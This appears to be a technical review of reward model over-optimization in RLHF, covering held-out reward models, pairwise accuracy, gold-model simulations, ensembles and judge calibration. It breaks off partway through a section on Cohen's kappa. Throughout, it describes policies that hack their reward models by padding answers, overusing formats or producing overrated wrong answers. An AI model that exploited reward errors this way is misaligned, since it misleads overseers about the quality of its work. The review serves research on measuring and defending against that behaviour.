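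Bai and colleagues trained policies in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes scored the policies throughout. The scores from the training and held-out reward models always agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out score lower. In the run the paper highlights, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The KL penalty was so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary, so the runs show roughly what happens without that defence.

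The design catches errors peculiar to one half of the labels. Suppose answers opening with "Great question" happened to win unusually often in the first half, but no more often than they lost in the second. The first reward model scores answers higher for using the phrase, so the policy learns to use it. The second reward model doesn't, so a gap opens between the two scores. But if crowdworkers favoured long answers in both halves, both scores rise as the policy pads its answers, and no gap appears. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way.

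Another of their tests shows what such a failure might look like. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with false details, such as a total of 270 electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the second answer. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because people had written both answers, whereas the training data contained only answers from language models. If that data were split at random, both halves would lack answers written by people, so the held-out reward model would probably make the same mistake.

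The two reward models can also share errors that don't come from the labels. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models make correlated errors when they start from the same pretrained model, and that reward models trained on the same preference data still inherit different values from pretraining. Splitting the labels doesn't remove errors that come from a shared pretrained model, so a stricter check would use a different pretrained model as well as different annotators.

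*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a recent example of the divergence, using reward models that are language models and can reason in text before deciding. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from a separate evaluator fell from 803 to 502. Which reward model looked better also depended on the checkpoint. The policy in this run, whose reward model was specially trained, peaked at 803 on the separate evaluator, against 542 for a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model, but by step 460 it was behind, at 502 to 542. The paper describes the result as a divergence between two evaluators, not a decline in quality as people would judge it.

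Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two reward scores into a predicted win rate, which they could check against the crowdworkers' votes. The votes showed large improvements during training, but the size of the improvements did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers having drifted away from the reward model's training data.

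To fix this, they collected new comparisons from the latest policies and retrained the reward model. The new model agreed with people on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original dataset, 70% of those where an earlier reward model had picked the best of several answers, and 67% of those from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some or all of this decline may come from harder choices rather than exploited errors, because two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

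### Pairwise accuracy

Those percentages are *pairwise accuracies*. For a set $S$ of held-out comparisons in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r_\phi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\phi(x, y_w) > r_\phi(x, y_l)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. The practical ceiling is well below 100%, because the labels are noisy. If two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, as the InstructGPT contractors did, a model that always sided with the majority would match a single annotator's choice at most 84% of the time.

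Several of the defences described earlier cannot change a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data. A KL penalty and early stopping do not change the reward model. Reward shaping with an increasing function changes the scores but not their order, so accuracy stays the same. Accuracy can help to compare only those defences that change how the reward model ranks answers, such as new training data or an ensemble. Even for these defences, it is useful only if it predicts how good the trained policy will be.

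### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested that prediction with human voters. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Frick and colleagues used the same procedure for all nine reward models. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer from a random rank as the rejected one, using the same random ranks for every reward model. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without scoring any new answers during training.

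They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 blind votes. The table lists the Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
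|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Four policies scored clearly higher than the untuned model, and four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. The best policy scored 38 points above the untuned model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest one produced the lowest score, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

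Frick and colleagues then asked which low-compute measurements of a reward model would have predicted these scores. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 separate Arena votes they had collected on answers from 20 well-known models, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area.

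Measures of how accurately a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with the outcome. Frick and colleagues suggest that such rankings are too coarse. A reward model can learn that GPT-4 generally writes better answers than a small model and still be bad at choosing among 16 answers from a single model, which was its task in this experiment.

The correlation with RewardBench was negative, but this doesn't show that a low score is a good sign. The nine models were selected for scoring well, and the remaining differences among them may be mostly noise or tuning to the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of tuning in *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark's successor. Scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

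Nine reward models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for 0.77 being the best result from dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category. A single model can also make a large difference. For the figures in the table, the correlation is about 0.60 with all nine models and about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

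Both the predictor and the outcome came from votes on the same website. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlations with accuracy on correctness did not change. Part of the prediction therefore seems to rest on style preferences that both sets of voters share.

The use of DPO is the biggest limitation for a study of reward hacking. Each reward model scored its answers once, before training began, so the policy never received a reward for new answers and had little opportunity to search for ones that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that online methods, which keep scoring the policy's latest answers, may be more prone to over-optimization and may need different qualities in a reward model.

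### Accuracy under reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested PPO, the online reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT also used. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

They began with best-of-$n$ sampling. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. Across models, the average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Best-of-$n$ is nearly the same task as the benchmark, since both involve picking a good answer from a short list.

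The PPO results were different. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies roughly matched a version trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO version averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 for the starting model.

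Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this because they had a different origin from the policy. Even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the drop remained. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the model itself.

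A reward model related to the policy seems to work better for training, but an evaluator related to that reward model is more likely to have the same errors. A developer who trains with a reward model related to the policy should therefore choose a held-out reward model that is unrelated to the training one.

The plateau is weaker evidence about hacking than it may seem, because Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint over a range of settings, which hides any later decline. They also measured success by standard tests rather than human preference.

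*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences that vary from user to user, reports that its scores only weakly predicted the quality of the resulting answers, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for PPO. The two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse. All the coefficients are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the test had ranked only six reward models, so the differences between the benchmarks may well be noise.

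### Why equal accuracy can give unequal policies

Accuracy counts errors without regard to their kind. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the consequences in a simulation. They trained ten reward models from the same base, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Every model took a turn at playing the part of people while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved,

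$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward in the simulation, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the imperfect reward model and $\pi^\dagger$ is one trained directly on the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still achieve very different fractions.

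Part of the explanation is that random errors and systematic errors can produce the same accuracy. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let $d$ be the share of the score's variance that comes from the true reward. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form, with the angle in radians:

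$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{3.1416}$$

On average, each extra point of score then adds $d$ points of true reward. A reward model with 75% accuracy has $d = 0.5$, and one with 65% accuracy has $d = 0.21$. The true reward rises by less than the score, but it never falls, however much the policy raises the score.

Reward hacking lowers the true reward, so it requires errors that are not independent noise. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-$n$ experiments, the true reward hardly dropped as selection became stronger when a model trained on unaltered labels stood in for people. When the stand-in was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the true reward declined for nearly every reward model. Pairings of reward model and stand-in with similar accuracy appeared in both groups.

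It also matters which answers the errors affect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case they consider, the log-odds of an answer $y$ change at a rate governed by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground if its score is above average, and gains faster if it is already common. An error that leaves a bad answer below the average therefore does little harm, since the answer is on its way out anyway. Overrating a common bad answer does much more. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, policy gradient can get stuck on it for a long time, and a reward model that underrates the mediocre answer avoids the delay.

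Errors on rare answers also have little effect, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues' proof requires these answers to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. This matters for reward hacking because an exploit that is very rare in the starting policy's answers may still take over eventually.

Shang and colleagues used the analysis to build accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. Across several datasets and three model families, these measures usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations could still be weak.

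Wen and colleagues found that tests did not consistently predict better when they used answers from the model that the developer was about to train. Using such answers raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers predicted best, presumably because training soon moves the policy to answers of that standard. For best-of-$n$, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.

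A reward model can also pick the better answer for the wrong reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. They used Google's Gemini-3-Pro to write a reference explanation for each comparison and to check whether the reward model's explanation made the same point. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly picks the kinder of two answers, but its explanation is that the answer has bullet points.

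| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Correct verdicts with wrong reason, Qwen3-14B (%) | Correct verdicts with wrong reason, RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are within a point of each other on accuracy. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

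This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways that matter, and a written explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. The measure may also favour explanations that resemble Gemini's, since Gemini scored best when Lai and colleagues tested it in the same way, although they did check its decisions against human annotators. A related result is harder to dismiss. When they trained Qwen3-14B further on correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have seen an improvement, but the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

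### Reward variance

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but the first gives the policy much less to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

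The time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward model's scores to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still raise the true reward very slowly.

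To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B. They varied the share of training prompts whose answers came from that policy. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A fixed reward model served as the true reward, standing in for human preferences. They also made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, and put all the models on a common scale.

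| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative sign is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues say it is not a general rule. The average of variance and accuracy predicted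 the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance speeds up hacking as well as learning. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. The reward models most likely to cause hacking were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. Among the five imperfect reward models, the one trained on no answers from the policy was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the answers it scored during the policy's training, so an ordinary held-out test would have picked the wrong model.

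Because variance depends on the policy's answers, the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increases in true reward. A new reward model offered as a defence could therefore do better than the standard one with one starting policy and worse with another.

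## The gold reward model as simulated ground truth

When a held-out reward model disagrees with the training reward model, both may be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed this ambiguity with a simulation in which one large reward model is right by definition. This *gold reward model* replaces people as both the source of preference labels and the final measure of quality. Unlike people, it can cheaply score millions of answers, so researchers can track the true reward throughout optimization. The experiments by Wen et al. and Razin et al. described above used the same idea.

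### From gold labels to a curve

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. The simulation has four steps.

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.
2. Smaller reward models, called *proxies*, learn from these labels. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
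3. The researchers optimize the policy against one proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or with PPO. The gold model plays no part in this step.
4. Both models score the resulting answers, and the researchers plot the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The starting policy's average score counts as zero.

The proxy score kept rising with distance, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt in the best-of-$n$ experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Scores for a single prompt are noisy, so the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

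Later work found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from grading answers against a list of criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two simple formulas fit the gold score $R$, one for each method:

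$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization pulls the score back down. Each method has its own values.

For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

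$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The gain in gold reward falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails near that point.

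Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then used it to predict the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the predictions matched the results well.

Independent noise in the proxy's scores cannot make the gold score fall, as the previous section explained, so Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, so the whole advantage of a larger proxy appeared as a smaller $\beta$.

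A defence can work by lowering $\beta$, which raises the curve, or by stopping the policy before it goes too far along the existing curve. In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner, since policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, which affects the shape of the curve. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used a small penalty and averaged two gold models. In the run it describes in most detail, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across the four pairings of policy and proxy, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's final gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. If the undefended policy levels off like this, there is no collapse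 to prevent, so a defence can show a benefit only by reaching a higher plateau.

The formulas can also predict the effect of a defence that nobody has yet tried. Suppose developers retrain the proxy on fresh gold labels after each of $k$ rounds, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k.$$

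The last term is the benefit of retraining. Taken literally, the formula implies that with $k$ rounds the peak is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, so twenty rounds would give twenty times the gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites later work in which retraining reduced over-optimization, but with diminishing gains.

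### The benefit depends on the stopping point

If a defence halves the proxy's $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.125 on the best-of-$n$ curve with $\alpha = 1$, the peak moves from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ and the peak gain rises from 1 to 2.

| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from ($n$) | Undefended gain | Defended gain | Benefit of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
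| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The benefit is $d^2/8$, so it grows sixteenfold from the first row to the last, although the defence stays the same. Percentages exaggerate this growth further because the undefended gain is shrinking. The defended gain is 17% larger than the undefended gain at $d = 1$ and 150% larger at $d = 3$. If each policy stops at its own peak, the benefit is exactly 1.

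The second column shows which of these benefits are observable. Frick and colleagues had their reward models choose among 16 answers, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.35. At that distance, the benefit of this defence would be 0.23. Reaching the defended peak would take 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach much greater distances than best-of-$n$, but its formula is also more sensitive to $\beta$. With the same coefficients, halving $\beta$ would move the peak from $d = 20$ to about 1,100, far outside the range of any experiment.

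### Ensembles in simulation

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design to test a defence in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the simulation with openly available models: a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a policy with 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold labels at random to mimic the frequent disagreement among human annotators.

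Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

Suppose four proxies give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.8. The mean ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.8, because one proxy overrates it. The minimum ranks the second higher, 1.8 to 1. The third rule, which penalizes disagreement, also ranks the second higher, because with $\lambda = 0.5$ it reduces the first answer's score to zero.

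In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the proxies' scores still led to over-optimization, but the other two rules for combining them did not.

Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered performance.

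The 75% figure was measured at the end of the run, at a distance of about 2.9, after the single proxy's gold score had peaked, so the ensemble's advantage includes the single proxy's decline. Coste and colleagues used noisy labels partly because they found over-optimization hard to observe without them at the values of $n$ that were feasible for them.

They also had the gold model compare the final answers prompt by prompt. With noisy labels, the minimum rule won 58.3% of best-of-$n$ comparisons against single proxies, and the mean won 57.8%. The gain sounds much larger as a 75% higher score than as a 58% win rate. The win rates also barely differ between the rule that over-optimized and the one that didn't.

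Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models trained with human labels. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues had used. Both did better than single reward models.

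Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. All the ensemble members made the same mistake, so combining their scores didn't help. The simulation may have missed this because random label flips don't favour any particular format or length, whereas human labels can.

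*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a more recent paper, trained policies on the minimum of two proxies from different model families and had language models from a third family judge the results. The policies won 61.4% of comparisons with the starting policy, against 66.6% for policies trained without the defence, and their answers grew to 728 tokens on average. The experiment used small models and only two training runs with the ensemble, so it doesn't show that ensembles usually do harm. But taking the minimum, which had prevented over-optimization in one simulation, did worse here than no defence when judged by models that had not supplied the labels.

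### How much the training data allows

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

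In this argument, answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above average when $N$ is large. Best-of-$N$ sampling has a divergence $K$ of about $\log N - 1$, so even a perfect reward model yields a gain that grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. The distance $d$ is equal to $\sqrt{K}$, which explains why the older curves start out roughly linear in $d$.

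The data sets a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others. A policy that relies on these comparisons can't expect to do better than picking the best of those $2M$ answers, which gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. The lower of the two limits applies. (The full version also allows for answers that are irrelevant to the prompt.)

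The new law's ceiling is compatible with the peak in the older best-of-$n$ formula, because the law describes the best result a developer could get from the data, while Gao and colleagues' curve describes what happens as a policy is optimised further. If $\alpha$ stays fixed and the peak height $\alpha^2/4\beta$ grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, then the peak distance $\alpha/2\beta$ must grow at the same rate. The divergence at the peak is the square of that distance, so it grows as $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues also advise, from a different argument, that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

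A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ as high as 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

For the smallest proxy and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for $\sqrt{\log M}$, and it fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$.

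The experiments record only the peak gold score, so they don't test how the score falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

If the law holds, extra data raises the peak very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about seven times as many to raise the peak by 10%. A defence that achieves the same increase with the existing data is therefore valuable.

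More data also reduces the spurious share of the proxy's gain, which is the part that the gold score doesn't support. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, with the best of 64 answers, this share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

### Where the gold model differs from people

Write $r_{\text{gold}}$ for the gold score and $r^*$ for people's considered preference. On a common scale, the proxy's error splits into two parts:

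$$r_\phi - r^* = (r_\phi - r_{\text{gold}}) + (r_{\text{gold}} - r^*).$$

The simulation measures the first part and treats the second as zero, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Real annotators can choose answers that only appear to meet their wishes, and the simulation leaves out the resulting over-optimization.

Their riddle shows that the second part isn't zero. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a sentence describing a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", 0.48. The simulation would therefore count replacing the right answer with the pothole one as an improvement, and a defence that prevented the replacement would look harmful. A policy may even learn to produce bad answers that the gold model scores highly.

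A second gold model helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The two gold models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* have different base models but come from the same project. They agreed with each other on 91.4% of test pairs, while two outside judges agreed with their average on 85.4% and 86.4%. In the auditing experiments, where gold scores also entered the training reward, the researchers switched to the outside judges as their main measure.

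Gold labels are also more consistent than people's. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred, however small the difference. Coste and colleagues flipped some labels at random, which only partly fixes this, because a close pair is as likely to be mislabelled as a lopsided one. Aouad and colleagues added noise more realistically by drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped close pairs more often and changed 33.6% of all labels. With enough data, a proxy can average out either kind of noise, but not a bias that many annotators share.

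A proxy from the gold model's own family might learn to match it more easily than it could learn human preferences, which would make an undefended policy look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a gold model and proxies from different families, so the pattern doesn't depend on a shared family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* suggests that the effect on accuracy is small. Its Llama proxy, related to one of the two gold models, matched 79.7% of held-out gold labels, and its OLMo proxy, related to neither, matched 78.6%. The Qwen proxy, also related to one of them, matched 86.6%, but it was larger.

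*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether results from a simulation carry over to people. Its simulated annotators were prompted language models instead of a gold reward model. The team used a set of methods to train models on simulated labels and ranked the results by simulated votes, then repeated the process with human labels and human votes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models the team had not trained itself.

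Dubois and colleagues had to use 13 different simulated annotators and flip 25% of the labels to reproduce the over-optimization that occurred with human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%), but training on its labels did not reproduce the over-optimization. A developer who had used only that prompt would have concluded that no defence was needed.

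That test compared general methods such as PPO and best-of-$n$, which differed more from each other than two versions of a defence usually do. The result supports using simulation to choose which defences to test on people. A simulated gain can also show that a defence works against errors caused by a small reward model or too little data. The gain can't be converted into a human win rate, because the conversion depends on $r_{\text{gold}} - r^*$ for the trained policy's own answers, and people must compare those answers to measure that difference.

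## Language-model judges and their calibration against people

Most papers on defences have a language model compare the trained policies' answers. In *pairwise* judging, the model reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, often after writing a short explanation. In *single-answer* judging, it reads one answer, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and gives a rating, such as 1 to 5, or a verdict, such as "correct". Single-answer judging doesn't need a second answer for comparison, but a five-point scale hides small differences. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls pairwise judging the dominant form and cites evidence that its verdicts are less noisy and closer to human preferences than single ratings.

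### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be high for bad reasons. Suppose people prefer the defended policy's answer on 80% of prompts. A judge that picks the defended policy every time, whatever the answers contain, agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

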